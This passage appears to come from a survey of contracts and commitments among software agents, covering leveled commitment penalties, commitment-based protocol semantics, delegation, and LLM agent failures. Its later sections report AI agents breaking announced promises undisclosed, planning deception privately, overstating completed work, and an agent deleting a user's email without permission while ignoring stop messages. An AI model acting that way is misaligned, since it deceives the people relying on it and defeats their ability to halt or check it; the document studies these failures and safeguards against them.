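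A manager that could choose the penalty alone would set it at 40. It would then expect 59 and the contractor 34.5, for a total of 93.5. The manager could expect the same 59 by lowering the price by 9 and setting the penalty at 19. The contractor would still leave for any offer above 40, the total would stay at 98, and the contractor would expect 39. *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) proves that the parties can divide the gains from flexibility however they like without reducing them, provided each party benefits. To do so, they should bargain over the price and adjust the penalties to match.

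These figures compare contracts already signed, but the contractor might do better not to sign. If it waits for the outside offer, it expects 50, which is more than the 30 it would get from a binding contract. If the manager's alternative, worth 40, is available from the start, the two expect 90 in total without a contract. A binding contract gives them only 80, so no price can make it attractive to both.

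With the right penalty, they can reach a deal. If the manager pays 6 more than in the original contract and the penalty is 4, the contractor again leaves for offers above 40. The contractor expects 54 and the manager expects 44, so both do better than if they waited. Making a contract easier to leave can therefore make more agents willing to sign it.

The result depends on the manager's alternative still being available when the contractor withdraws. Suppose the manager had to turn down the alternative worth 40 to sign, and gets only 10 if the contractor withdraws. Even with the best penalty, their combined expected payoff is 84.5, less than the 90 they would get without a deal. Sandholm and Lesser likewise find that leveled commitment stops helping if a party's fallback gets too much worse between signing and withdrawal.

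### When either party may leave

In the example, only the contractor's prospects were uncertain. But both parties may receive outside offers. The party that leaves pays the other a penalty, and both are then free of the contract. Each may therefore stay in a contract it would like to leave, hoping that the other will leave first.

Sandholm and Lesser describe a case in which the manager may find another contractor at a price between 0 and 100, and the contractor may find another job paying between 0 and 110, with every amount in each range equally likely. On average the manager would pay 50 elsewhere and the contractor would earn 55. The manager therefore won't agree to pay more than 50 and the contractor won't accept less than 55, so no binding contract is possible.

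They then consider a contract with a price of 52.5 and a penalty for leaving of 30 for the manager and 20 for the contractor. The contractor must announce first whether it is leaving, and neither party can see the other's outside offer. If the contractor stays, the manager will leave only if it has found a price below 22.5, since it must also pay the penalty. The chance of that is 22.5%.

If the contractor ignored this possibility, it would leave for any job paying more than 72.5, the price plus its penalty. But by staying it has a 22.5% chance of taking the outside job and collecting 30 as well. With an outside job worth *b*, it should leave only if:

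b − 20 > 0.225 × (b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5

The inequality holds when *b* is above 87.0. A contractor with an offer of 80 will therefore stay, although the contract pays 52.5 and leaving would bring it 60 after the penalty. If the manager stays too, the contractor gets the lower amount. The manager also does worse on average, because the prices it could have found elsewhere average about 61, or 41 after it receives the contractor's penalty.

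Even with this waste, the contract helps both parties. The contractor expects about 61.7 instead of 55, and the manager expects to pay about 45.8 instead of 50. Sandholm and Lesser get similar results when the parties announce their decisions at the same time. With penalties of 26.25 for the manager and 30 for the contractor, each still holds out for a better offer than it would if it ignored what the other might do, and both do better than without a contract.

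They also prove more generally that, for any binding contract, some leveled commitment contract gives both parties a higher expected gain than the binding contract does if two conditions hold. The contractor's outside offers must have an upper limit, and there must be some chance that the manager will find an outside price below what the contractor expects to earn elsewhere. A matching result holds when the contractor may find a job paying more than the manager expects to pay elsewhere.

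The proof avoids the waiting problem by setting the contractor's penalty so high that the contractor will never leave, so the manager has nothing to wait for. It sets the manager's penalty equal to the contract price minus what the contractor expects to earn elsewhere. The contractor then loses nothing on average if the manager leaves, and the manager leaves only when doing so saves money after paying the penalty. A small increase in the price gives the contractor a share of that saving. The theorem therefore guarantees that a good contract exists, but under the contract constructed in the proof, only the manager would ever withdraw.

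### Choosing the rules for withdrawal

When both parties want to withdraw, who pays a penalty depends on how they announce it. If they announce in turn, only the first to withdraw pays. If they announce simultaneously, the contract can make both pay or neither. Sandholm and Zhou found that all these protocols give the same expected total payoff when each uses its optimal price and penalties. This result fails if the parties are not risk neutral, meaning that they care about how much the outcome could vary as well as its average.

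The choice can then depend on practical matters. Sandholm and Lesser favour announcements in turn if the aim is to make a good strategy easy to work out, because the second party only has to compare its outside offer with the contract. Simultaneous announcements with no payment when both leave require the fewest transfers. They are hard to arrange over a network, however, because a party that sees the other withdraw can collect the penalty by claiming that it meant to stay. Sandholm and Lesser propose that each party send its decision in encrypted form and release the key only after receiving the other's message.

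In a larger market, one withdrawal can set off others. A contractor that loses a job may need to leave a contract with its own supplier, and agents may repeatedly leave and remake the same deals. Sandholm and Lesser recommend penalties that rise over time, so that an agent pays little to leave early, while its partner has made few plans, and more once others depend on it.

Sandholm and Lesser also report that Mitsubishi used leveled commitment in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan. They contrast their method with the US Federal Communications Commission's radio spectrum auctions, in which bidders could withdraw a winning bid. If the spectrum then sold for less, the bidder had to pay the difference. This protected the seller, but a bidder had to decide whether to withdraw before knowing how much withdrawal would cost.

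### Beliefs and collectable penalties

To choose good penalties, the parties need to know how likely various outside offers are. Sandholm and Lesser assume that both know the probabilities for both sides, that the two sides' offers are independent, and that each party cares only about its average gain. One party's mistaken beliefs can reduce the other's expected gain from a given contract only when both parties' futures are uncertain. In the case above, suppose the contractor wrongly thinks the manager has a 50% chance of leaving. It will then hold out for an offer above 122.5, which is more than any it could receive. Because the contractor never leaves, the manager never collects its penalty, and the manager's expected cost rises from 45.8 to almost 50, which is what it would have paid without the contract.

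LLM agents would find it hard to supply these probabilities. The models in Fradkin and Krishnan's study often misjudged their own chances of completing a task, and here an agent would also have to estimate what offers its partner might receive. If people set the penalties from past market data, agents would have less to estimate, although they would still have to judge when to leave.

Someone must also be able to collect the penalty from the agent or its owner. In the one-sided example, a manager that relies on a penalty of 20 expects to gain 55. If the contractor can withdraw without paying, it will leave for any offer above 30, and the manager will get 43. A clause barring withdrawal would do no better, because nothing would make the contractor obey it either.

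## Commitments as the meaning of protocol messages

The parties have to agree that there was a promise before anyone can collect a penalty for breaking it. A protocol that only lists the permitted messages and their order doesn't specify which messages are promises. Chopra and Singh (2011), in *Agent Communication*, describe a protocol in which a seller offers a book, the buyer accepts, and the seller may then send an updated offer. Suppose the update raises the price. If the first offer was a promise to sell, the seller has cancelled it and made a new one, but if it was only an indication of price, the seller has broken nothing. The agents' programmers may have chosen different readings, and both agents would still be following the protocol.

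A fixed order also rules out harmless behaviour. If the protocol requires the merchant to ship goods before the customer pays, a customer who pays early violates it, even though the merchant loses nothing. The designer can permit more sequences, but the protocol then becomes harder to program and some reasonable sequence will still be missing.

The name of a message doesn't determine its meaning either. A shop that quotes a price is usually offering to sell at that price, while a broker that quotes a share price is only reporting the last trade. Developers can agree on such meanings privately and build them into their agents. Chopra and Singh accept that many protocols work fairly well this way, but another developer's agent can't easily replace one of those agents.

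### Meanings based on beliefs

FIPA defined its messages by what the sender believes and intends. Its basic message is *inform*, which has a precondition and an intended effect. When agent *i* informs agent *j* that φ is true, they are:

Precondition: B<sub>i</sub> φ ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub> (Bif<sub>j</sub> φ ∨ Uif<sub>j</sub> φ)

Effect: B<sub>j</sub> φ

The precondition means that *i* believes φ and does not already believe that *j* has a view on whether φ is true. The intended effect is that *j* comes to believe φ. FIPA derived many of its other messages from this one. For example, a manager that sends *accept-proposal* informs a contractor that it intends the contractor to do the task. Formally, *accept-proposal* differs from *agree* only in which agent will act, and it does not oblige the manager to pay.

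Chopra and Singh object that outsiders can't check an agent's beliefs. Suppose a merchant tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday, and it doesn't. The merchant may have been mistaken, or lied, or been unsure and wanted the sale. The customer couldn't find out which without auditing the merchant's databases, and a sincere mistake would be little consolation. The precondition also rules out some ordinary messages. After a negotiation, an agent couldn't use *inform* to restate the agreed price, because it would believe the other side already knew it.

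Belief-based definitions came partly from work on assistants that helped people with tasks such as booking train tickets, where neither the user nor the assistant had a reason to mislead the other. The definitions can also work when one developer builds all the agents and can make sure that each sends a message only when it has the beliefs the message's definition requires.

Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings (2004), in *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol*, defend a simpler version. They drop the condition against telling agents what they already know, which they regard as a convention of human conversation. In their version, a contractor that sends *propose* informs the manager that it will intend to do the task if it believes the manager intends this too. They use such definitions to prove that the contract net terminates and that certain beliefs of the participants are mutually consistent.

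This kind of analysis can expose gaps in a design. Paurobally and colleagues found that a published diagram of the contract net didn't tie actions to particular agents, so it didn't prevent a manager from accepting a contractor that had never bid. But they assume the agents' sincerity and trust, so their proofs can't show which of two strangers has broken the rules.

### Commitments that both sides can see

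The alternative starts from the philosopher John Austin's observation that speaking is a form of action. A judge who declares a couple married makes them married, and a promise can likewise create a debt whatever the speaker privately intends. In the 1990s Cristiano Castelfranchi and Munindar Singh developed the idea of a social commitment, a responsibility that one agent has towards another. Chopra and Singh write it as:

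C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor promises the creditor to make the consequent true if the antecedent becomes true. In their example, a bookseller called EBook makes a commitment to a customer called Alice:

C(EBook, Alice, Alice pays $12, EBook sends *Brave New World*)

When Alice pays, the commitment becomes unconditional, or "detached". Its antecedent is now ⊤, which is always true. Sending the book discharges the commitment, even if EBook sends it before Alice pays. Alice and EBook can check both events without knowing anything about each other's beliefs.

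A commitment is discharged when its consequent becomes true, however that happens. *Communications*, an earlier analysis of messages between agents, set a stricter test for promises. A promise to shut a door was satisfied only if the speaker intended to shut it, and knew how to, right up until it was shut. The later definition no longer distinguishes success from luck, a difference that a creditor usually cannot observe.

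Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, define six operations on commitments:

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment begins |
| Discharge | Debtor | The commitment ends because the debtor has fulfilled it |
| Cancel | Debtor | The commitment ends unfulfilled, usually with a new one to compensate the creditor |
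| Release | Creditor | The debtor no longer has to fulfil the commitment |
| Assign | Creditor | Another agent becomes the creditor |
| Delegate | Debtor | Another agent becomes the debtor |

A debtor can therefore cancel its own commitment without the creditor's consent. Yolum and Singh leave it to each application to restrict such cancellations. One possible restriction is a withdrawal penalty, which Sandholm and Lesser studied.

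A manager can't create a commitment on a contractor's behalf, because only the debtor can create one. Fornara and Colombetti (2003), in *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language*, accommodate requests by adding an "unset" state. A request creates an unset commitment with the receiver as debtor, which binds nobody. If the receiver accepts, the commitment becomes pending, and it becomes active once its conditions are met. If the receiver rejects it, the commitment is cancelled. An unset commitment can have a time limit, so an unanswered request lapses.

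### A contract-net exchange as commitments

Suppose depot A asks for bids to deliver a parcel by Friday, and depot B offers to do it for 18. With binding bids, a successful exchange looks like this in Chopra and Singh's notation:

| Message or event | What it does | Commitments afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A sends *call for proposals* | Creates no commitment | None |
| B sends *propose* | B promises to deliver if A accepts | C(B, A, accepted, delivered) |
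| A sends *accept-proposal* | B's promise becomes unconditional, and A promises to pay on delivery | C(B, A, ⊤, delivered) and C(A, B, delivered, paid) |
| B delivers and sends *inform-done* | B's commitment is discharged, and A's becomes unconditional | C(A, B, ⊤, paid) |
| A pays 18 | A's commitment is discharged | None |

If A rejects the bid, it releases B from the commitment in the second row. The contract net with confirmation uses the same *propose* message, but in that protocol B becomes committed only when it sends *agree*.

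Suppose B's van breaks down and B sends *failure*, giving up its intention to deliver. That alone doesn't end B's commitment, so the protocol has to specify whether *failure* cancels it. If it doesn't, B violates the commitment when Friday passes. A owes nothing either way, because it promised to pay only on delivery.

If A is also to receive compensation, B needs to have made a second commitment, for example when it bid:

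C(B, A, violated(B, A, accepted, delivered), B pays A 10)

Chopra and Singh offer this as a general pattern for compensating a creditor when the debtor cancels or violates a commitment. The formula covers only violation, so if a protocol treats *failure* as cancellation, cancellation would have to trigger the payment too.

Suppose instead that A no longer needs the delivery and sends *cancel*. In terms of commitments, A is the creditor for the delivery and the debtor for the payment. It can release B from the duty to deliver, but its own promise to pay remains, so A owes 18 if B delivers anyway. To avoid this, A must also cancel that promise, and B may have negotiated compensation for such a cancellation. Writing out the commitments makes the designer decide who bears the cost of a late cancellation, a question the FIPA Request protocol leaves open.

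The table also assumes that B's report is true. In the contract net from Flores and Kremer's *A Principled Modular Approach to Construct Flexible Conversation Protocols*, a contractor sends its results with a proposal to discharge its commitment, and the commitment ends only when the manager accepts. This protects the manager from a false report but lets a dishonest manager refuse good work.

### Shortcuts and violations

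Yolum and Singh tested their approach on NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods. In a simplified version, the customer asks for a quote, the merchant sends one, and the customer accepts. The merchant then sends the encrypted goods, the customer sends a payment order, and the merchant replies with a receipt containing the decryption key.

Yolum and Singh define each message's effects instead of fixing this order. They use the event calculus, a logic in which a fact holds from the event that starts it until an event that ends it. By sending an acceptance, the customer promises to pay if it receives the goods. By sending the goods, the merchant promises a receipt if the customer pays. Agents can then send messages in any order the preconditions allow.

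For example, a merchant could send encrypted software that nobody had requested, as a trial. A check on message order would reject this exchange at its first step. Under Yolum and Singh's rules, the merchant has promised to send a receipt if the customer pays. The customer has promised nothing, so it can ignore the software without breaking a commitment. If it pays, the merchant's promise becomes unconditional, and sending the receipt discharges it.

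If the merchant takes the payment but never sends the receipt, an unconditional commitment remains. Yolum and Singh call a run of the protocol complete when no such commitments remain. An incomplete run is evidence of a violation, and the debtor named in the commitment is the agent responsible. An observer can check this from the messages and their definitions, without seeing the agents' code.

Agents can use the same definitions to plan. Yolum and Singh gave a planner a target state in which the merchant had delivered some software and the customer owed the payment. The planner found two routes to it. In one, the merchant sent a quote, the customer accepted and the merchant delivered. In the other, the customer accepted without waiting for a quote. An agent could run the planner again whenever the other side did something unexpected.

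Flores and Kremer measured flexibility by counting message sequences. Without counterproposals, their contract net allows 68 sequences, 8 of them successful, while FIPA's allows 4, 1 of them successful. Success takes at least five messages in their version and four in FIPA's. But by their formula, the eight successful sequences differ only in whether an agent combines an acceptance with its next proposal or sends the two separately. Allowing one counterproposal makes a more substantial difference, raising the total to 1,935 sequences, 375 of them successful.

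Detecting a violation also requires a deadline. Yolum and Singh's commitments have no time limits, so an unfulfilled commitment counts as a breach only once the exchange is over, and a slow merchant can always claim that the exchange is still going on. Fornara and Colombetti attach a time interval to each condition. If B promised to deliver by Friday and hasn't delivered by the end of that day, the commitment automatically becomes violated.

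### Who is answerable after delegation

Suppose B has promised to deliver a parcel to A and delegates the delivery to a courier, which loses the parcel. Under Yolum and Singh's definition, delegation ends B's commitment and creates a new one with the courier as debtor, so A has a claim only against the courier. They apply the same idea to payment in NetBill, where a customer that delegates payment to its bank makes the bank responsible for paying the merchant.

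Chopra and Singh define delegation as creating the courier's commitment and do not state that B's commitment ends. If both commitments stand, A can hold either B or the courier answerable. Flores and Kremer distinguish the debtor from the agent that performs the action, and hold the debtor responsible whether or not it performs the action itself. Under their definition, B can send the parcel by courier but remains answerable to A.

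Yolum and Singh's rule is the riskiest for the creditor, A, because B could transfer its commitment without A's consent to a courier that has no money to pay compensation. A is better protected if B's commitment remains in force until A releases it.

Chopra and Singh consider it a design error for one agent to create a commitment with another as debtor, even if the first has power over the second. For example, EBook can't just announce that another seller, BookWorld, owes Alice a book. BookWorld must first make a standing commitment to accept such instructions from EBook. When EBook sends one, BookWorld makes its own commitment to Alice.

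### Joint intentions

A commitment is a promise by one agent to another, but members of a team may also share a goal. Suppose A and B are both searching for a lost parcel and B finds it. If B stops looking without telling A, A will keep searching needlessly.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intentions, set out in *Teamwork* (1991), addresses this problem. If a member privately learns that the team's goal has been achieved, has become impossible or no longer matters, it can stop pursuing that goal. But it acquires a new goal of making what it has learned mutually believed, so that every member believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. B therefore has to tell A about the parcel, even if nobody wrote a rule for that situation.

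Milind Tambe built a system called STEAM on this theory and described it in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). His earlier simulated helicopter pilots followed coordination plans written for particular situations and failed when something unexpected happened. In one case, a company of pilots waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed. In another, the commander recognised that the mission was complete and flew home without telling the others.

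STEAM's general rules for teamwork required agents to establish mutual belief before abandoning a joint goal and to monitor whether teammates could still perform their roles. To limit messages, an agent weighed the burden of sending one against the likely harm of leaving its teammates uninformed. Tambe applied STEAM to two helicopter domains and to simulated soccer, and found that teams using this selective rule sent fewer messages than teams that always communicated. These agents were built to cooperate, so the tests did not show how the rules would work among unfamiliar agents.

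Yolum and Singh reject an earlier proposal to define messages by joint intentions, because outsiders can't verify mental states. A team could make the duty to report a public commitment, but it would still be triggered by what an agent privately knows. If B found the parcel and kept quiet, A could prove a breach only by showing later that B had known.

### Objections and replies

Reasoning about commitments takes computing power that simple agents may lack. Yolum and Singh reply that a designer can write the protocol in terms of commitments and then compile it into a finite state machine, a fixed table of states and permitted moves that an agent can follow without logical reasoning. The designer still has to choose the right commitments, which Chopra and Singh admit is difficult. They cite a foreign-exchange scenario that designers could formalise in several ways, each with different consequences,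 and recommend reusable patterns such as the compensation pattern.

Late messages can leave the parties with different views of what they owe. Suppose A has promised to pay B 18 for delivering a parcel, but sends a cancellation just as B makes the delivery. A treats the promise as cancelled in time, while B treats the 18 as already owed. The protocol needs a rule for this case, for example that a cancellation takes effect only when B receives it.

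Exchanges among three or more agents are harder, because a message between two of them normally leaves the others uninformed. Chopra and Singh propose adding messages that give each agent the information it needs. They also point to the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, which lets designers specify these operational details separately from the meaning of the messages. They maintain that meaning alone never requires a fixed order, but accept that each agent needs certain information before it can proceed.

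The most practical objection is that a commitment doesn't enforce itself. Fornara and Colombetti leave sanctions out of their definitions, and Flores and Kremer treat obedience as a separate question of norms, trust and reputation. Chopra and Singh place each commitment in a social or legal context, which often includes someone who can settle disputes and punish violations. For example, eBay may suspend a bidder who wins an auction and doesn't pay. A promise of compensation can also be broken, so the creditor eventually has to turn to an authority such as a local court.

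Paurobally and colleagues object that this approach tends to be centralised, often neglects legal issues, and discourages exchanges meant to share information. The criticism about centralisation applies more to punishing broken commitments than to detecting them. eBay needs power over its users to suspend an account, but two agents can each keep a record of the commitments between them. They may still need an outsider to decide whose record is right, and many LLM agents keep no such record.

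## How protocols behave when agents hold no explicit commitments

An agent can rely on another agent that has promised it nothing. For example, a reporting agent may need last week's sales figures every Monday at nine, and a bookkeeping agent happens to post them in a shared spreadsheet at eight. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* counts this as delegation, because the reporting agent has built the bookkeeping agent's action into its own plan. Castelfranchi's *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* notes that delegation in organisations usually has a narrower meaning, in which the delegator also passes on resources and responsibility.

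### Weak, mild and strict delegation

*Delegation and mental states*, by Troquard, Castelfranchi and colleagues, lists three levels of delegation: weak, mild and strict. In weak delegation, for example, a reporting agent reads figures that a bookkeeper posts to a spreadsheet. The reporting agent believes the bookkeeper can and will post them in time, and plans not to compile them itself. The bookkeeper has its own reasons for posting the figures and may not know that anyone else uses them.

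In mild delegation, one agent gets another to do something without asking for its agreement. For example, if a bookkeeper fills in any cell marked as missing, a reporting agent can get the cells it needs filled in by marking them on Sunday night.

In strict delegation, the reporting agent asks for the figures by nine and the bookkeeper agrees. They then mutually believe that the bookkeeper can do the task, intends to do it and is committed to the reporting agent. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this relationship a contract.

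Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007), in *Delegation and mental states*, express the difference between exploiting and inducing behaviour in logic. Their passive delegation matches the weak level, and their active delegation, in which the delegator acts to influence the other agent, is close to the mild one. For a delegator *i* that wants agent *j* to bring about φ, the main difference is:

Passive: ¬Bel<sub>i</sub> ¬Stit<sub>others</sub> F Stit<sub>j</sub> φ

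Active: Bel<sub>i</sub> ¬Stit<sub>others</sub> F Stit<sub>j</sub> φ

Stit means "see to it that", F means "at some point in the future", and "others" means every agent except *i*. A passive delegator *i* only waits, thinking it possible that *j* will bring about φ whatever *i* does. An active delegator believes that *j* won't do so unless *i* intervenes. Lorini and colleagues prove that an active delegator intends *j* to do the task and a passive one does not.

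The reporting agent loses something at each step down from a contract:

| Level | Why it expects the figures | What happens if the bookkeeper stops | Grounds for complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | The bookkeeper agreed to post them | The bookkeeper knows whom to warn | The agreement |
| Mild | Marked cells have worked before | No warning, but it can try another prompt | None |
| Weak | The bookkeeper usually posts them | It finds an empty spreadsheet at nine | None |

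It also has a weaker basis for planning. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, calculate a delegator's trust by multiplying the strength of four beliefs, which they assume to be independent:

trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

If the reporting agent puts each factor at 0.95, its trust is 0.81. Its trust falls to 0.43 if it puts persistence at 0.5 because it has no idea whether the bookkeeper will keep to its routine. A promise mainly supports the last two factors. Without one, the reporting agent has to infer them from the bookkeeper's habits, which may change for reasons unrelated to the report. Castelfranchi and Falcone warn that an overconfident delegator checks less and repairs failures late.

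### One task without commitments

Suppose a planning agent has to book hotel rooms for a 40-person workshop by noon on Friday, using a protocol with only two messages, *task* and *done*. On Monday it sends the task to a booking agent, which replies, "Sure, I'll have that booked by Friday." This reply has no effect under the protocol because it is neither a *task* nor a *done* message.

Suppose a booking agent writes to a hotel, and its session ends before the hotel answers. No rule requires the agent to report that it has stopped, so the planner receives no message and can't tell whether the agent is still working.

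On Wednesday the planner gives the task to a second booking agent, which chooses another hotel. Meanwhile, a reply from the first hotel restarts the first agent, which reserves 40 rooms. Both agents can work on the same task without breaking a rule, because the protocol has no message for withdrawing a task and doesn't limit tasks to one agent at a time.

On Thursday the sales team asks the first agent for 40 rooms on the same night, and the agent gives them the rooms it has just reserved for the planner. With an explicit commitment, it would have had to cancel its promise to the planner first. Without one, it has no rule for choosing between the two requests, so it follows the newer one.

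On Friday the second agent reports *done* after submitting the hotel's booking form, but the hotel hasn't accepted the booking. The planner marks the task complete even though the workshop has no rooms.

The last failure is not deciding who checks delegated work. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four options: the delegator can check it, ask the contractor to check it, ask a third agent, or leave it unchecked. A protocol that doesn't mention checking can easily leave the work unchecked. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes a better arrangement, in which a consultant's agent emailed a dry cleaner to arrange a pickup and then checked its own work against evidence it had not written, by monitoring the doorbell camera to confirm the pickup.

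### Whether LLM agents keep promises

An LLM agent's promise is text in its context, the limited text the model can use when it generates its next message. Whether the promise affects later behaviour depends on what else the context contains and how the model responds to it.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine frontier models on six standard games, each played once. The agents' intended actions were announced publicly, and each agent could then do something else. The researchers checked every combination of announcements for opportunities to break a promise, and sorted deviations by their effect on the agent's own payoff and on the group's. A deviation that raises the agent's payoff from 3 to 5 but lowers the group's total from 6 to 5 is selfish, while one that raises both is win-win. Altruistic deviations lower the agent's payoff but raise the group's,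 and sabotaging deviations lower both.

The agents deviated from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. This figure includes deviations that help everyone, and testing every combination may include announcements the models would seldom choose themselves, so it doesn't show that they would betray a partner more than half the time in ordinary work. Most of the models broke promises without saying so, which would make the behaviour harder to detect by reading what an agent writes.

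A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had three models play six games for ten rounds each. In each round, an agent stated a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. This distinguished agents that changed their minds from agents that had never intended to do what they announced. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the deviations from the announcement were already in the private plan. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a model can write a plan that contradicts its announcement without describing the contradiction as a broken promise.

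The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another, so a single honesty score would be misleading. Some models also treated an announcement as binding, while others treated it as talk with no consequences. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth. Chopra and Singh described the same problem with a seller's offer, but the programmers in their example could at least find out which meaning each had built in. A developer who combines models from different companies has to test them together to learn how each one treats an announcement.

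An agent may also make a promise it could never keep, such as offering to check a price again tomorrow when nothing will restart it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies such promises by varying the facilities an agent has, such as memory, and testing whether the model knows which ones are available. It distinguishes them from failures to keep feasible promises, for which it cites three other 2026 studies. Shin found that agents agreed to instructions about how to work and then broke them, Smyth and colleagues found that agents overstated the work they had completed, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports differed from the logs of what agents had done. A penalty may discourage selfish deviation, but it won't help an agent that doesn't know it can't do what it has promised.

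### How teams of LLM agents fail

Many failures occur when no agent has anything to gain from them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy of failures from 150 records of agents working together. Human annotators applied it consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks.

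The taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. Several resemble what went wrong with the hotel. Agents stop before the task is finished, repeat completed steps, lose earlier parts of the conversation, or accept results with little or no checking. Other types include withholding information that another agent needs and failing to ask when a request is unclear.

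Explicit commitments would help with only some of these failures. A record of each agent's promises would expose an agent that stopped early, but an agent that misunderstood the request would promise the wrong thing. Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy classifies failures, but they did not compare teams with and without recorded promises.

It can also be hard to work out which agent caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and tested automated methods of assigning responsibility. With models available in early 2025, the best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the decisive step was right 14.2% of the time. Explicit commitments would simplify part of this work, because each one records which agent is the debtor, responsible for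 fulfilling it. Someone would still have to trace failures in which every agent did what it had promised.

### An instruction lost from context

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an agent program she was using, had started deleting her email without permission. She had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

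According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more text, and the instruction to wait was lost. Willison (2026) reproduced her post and a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

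The evidence comes from Yue herself, and accounts of the damage differ. Goldman wrote that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. The cause is also partly uncertain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive. She thought she might have missed one but had not worked that out.

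If her diagnosis is right, the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from, so the agent didn't weigh it against a better offer, as a contractor might. The test inbox could not reveal the problem because it was too small to trigger compaction. The lost instruction can't explain why the agent ignored four new messages. Like FIPA's *cancel*, a stop message sent through the chat works only if the agent complies, whereas shutting down the program works regardless.

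### Message rules that work without promises

A protocol can prevent some of these failures without relying on promises, by restricting which messages an agent is able to send. Munindar Singh designed the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL) in 2011 for this kind of protocol. It specifies what information each message needs and what information it adds, and leaves the order of messages to follow from that. A BSPL protocol for the hotel might contain these messages:

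- Planner to booker: *request* (**out** ID, **out** dates)
- Booker to planner: *offer* (**in** ID, **in** dates, **out** hotel)
- Planner to booker: *accept* (**in** ID, **in** hotel, **out** decision, **out** payment)
- Planner to booker: *reject* (**in** ID, **in** hotel, **out** decision)
- Booker to planner: *confirm* (**in** ID, **in** payment, **out** booking number)

A sender must already know every item marked "in", and it supplies a value for every item marked "out". The ID is a key, so every other item can have only one value per ID. The planner therefore can't both accept and reject an offer, because both messages set the decision. The booker can't confirm before the planner accepts, because only *accept* supplies the payment details. Each agent can apply these rules using its own record of messages sent and received, even if messages arrive late or out of order.

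A designer can also check a protocol for conflicts before anyone uses it. If two booking agents could each supply the booking number for the same ID, the check would fail, and the designer would have to make the planner choose one agent. This would prevent the duplicated booking unless the planner opened a second ID for the other agent.

For an LLM agent, ordinary software can keep the record and block any message whose inputs are missing. But BSPL determines which messages an agent may send and never obliges it to send one. The booking agent could still take the payment and then send nothing. It could also invent a booking number, because the rules require a value but don't check that it is true. The sales team's request would have its own ID, so the protocol would not stop the agent from giving the same rooms to both parties.

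### Task records outside the model

A shared task record can deal with silent agents and competing requests. The record shows which agent holds each task and when that agent must next renew its claim. For example, a booking agent might claim a hotel task and have to renew the claim every hour. If the agent's session ends, the claim expires within the hour, and the planner can reassign the task. Such expiring claims, called leases, have long been common in distributed computing.

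An agent whose lease has expired may still be working slowly, or it may restart later, as the first booking agent did. The database can handle this by numbering the claims. Once the second agent has claim 2, the booking system rejects any reservation that arrives with the first agent's claim 1. The record can also link reserved rooms to the workshop, so that the booking system won't transfer them to the sales team until the planner releases them. The agents don't need to remember any promise, because the booking system checks the record.

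Two conditions determine how far this works. The agent must have no other way to make a booking, or it can bypass the record. The booking system should also write the entries it can observe, such as the hotel's confirmation number, because if agents describe their own progress, the record will include the kind of false reports that Smyth and colleagues found.

Storing Yue's instruction outside the conversation would also have helped, because software could have reinserted it after each compaction. It would still have been only an instruction, though, with nothing to enforce it.

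### Norms, reputation and deposits

A norm applies to everyone in a role, whether or not they have promised anything. A market for booking agents might require every agent to report within an hour of stopping work, and suspend those that don't. This gives the planner grounds for complaint without an agreement, but only if someone monitors the agents and can suspend them. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that a norm changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent knows about it and that knowledge affects its goals. For a norm to affect an LLM agent this way, it will usually need to be in the agent's context. A suspension may affect the agent's owner more than the agent, since the model won't remember it in the next session unless somebody stores a record of it.

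Reputation and repeated dealings can make it profitable to deliver. Suppose a customer pays a booking agent's owner 18 in advance for a job that costs 12 to do. The owner gains 6 by doing the job and 18 by taking the money and doing nothing. If the customer leaves after being cheated, and an honest owner has a probability *q* of getting another job each time, honesty pays when:

6 / (1 − q) ≥ 18

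This requires *q* to be at least two-thirds. A deposit that the owner loses if it doesn't deliver lowers the gain from cheating. With a deposit of 6, *q* only needs to be at least one-half, and with a deposit of 12 the owner gains nothing by cheating even if it expects no more jobs. The deposit works like the withdrawal penalties in a leveled commitment contract, except that the owner hands over the money in advance.

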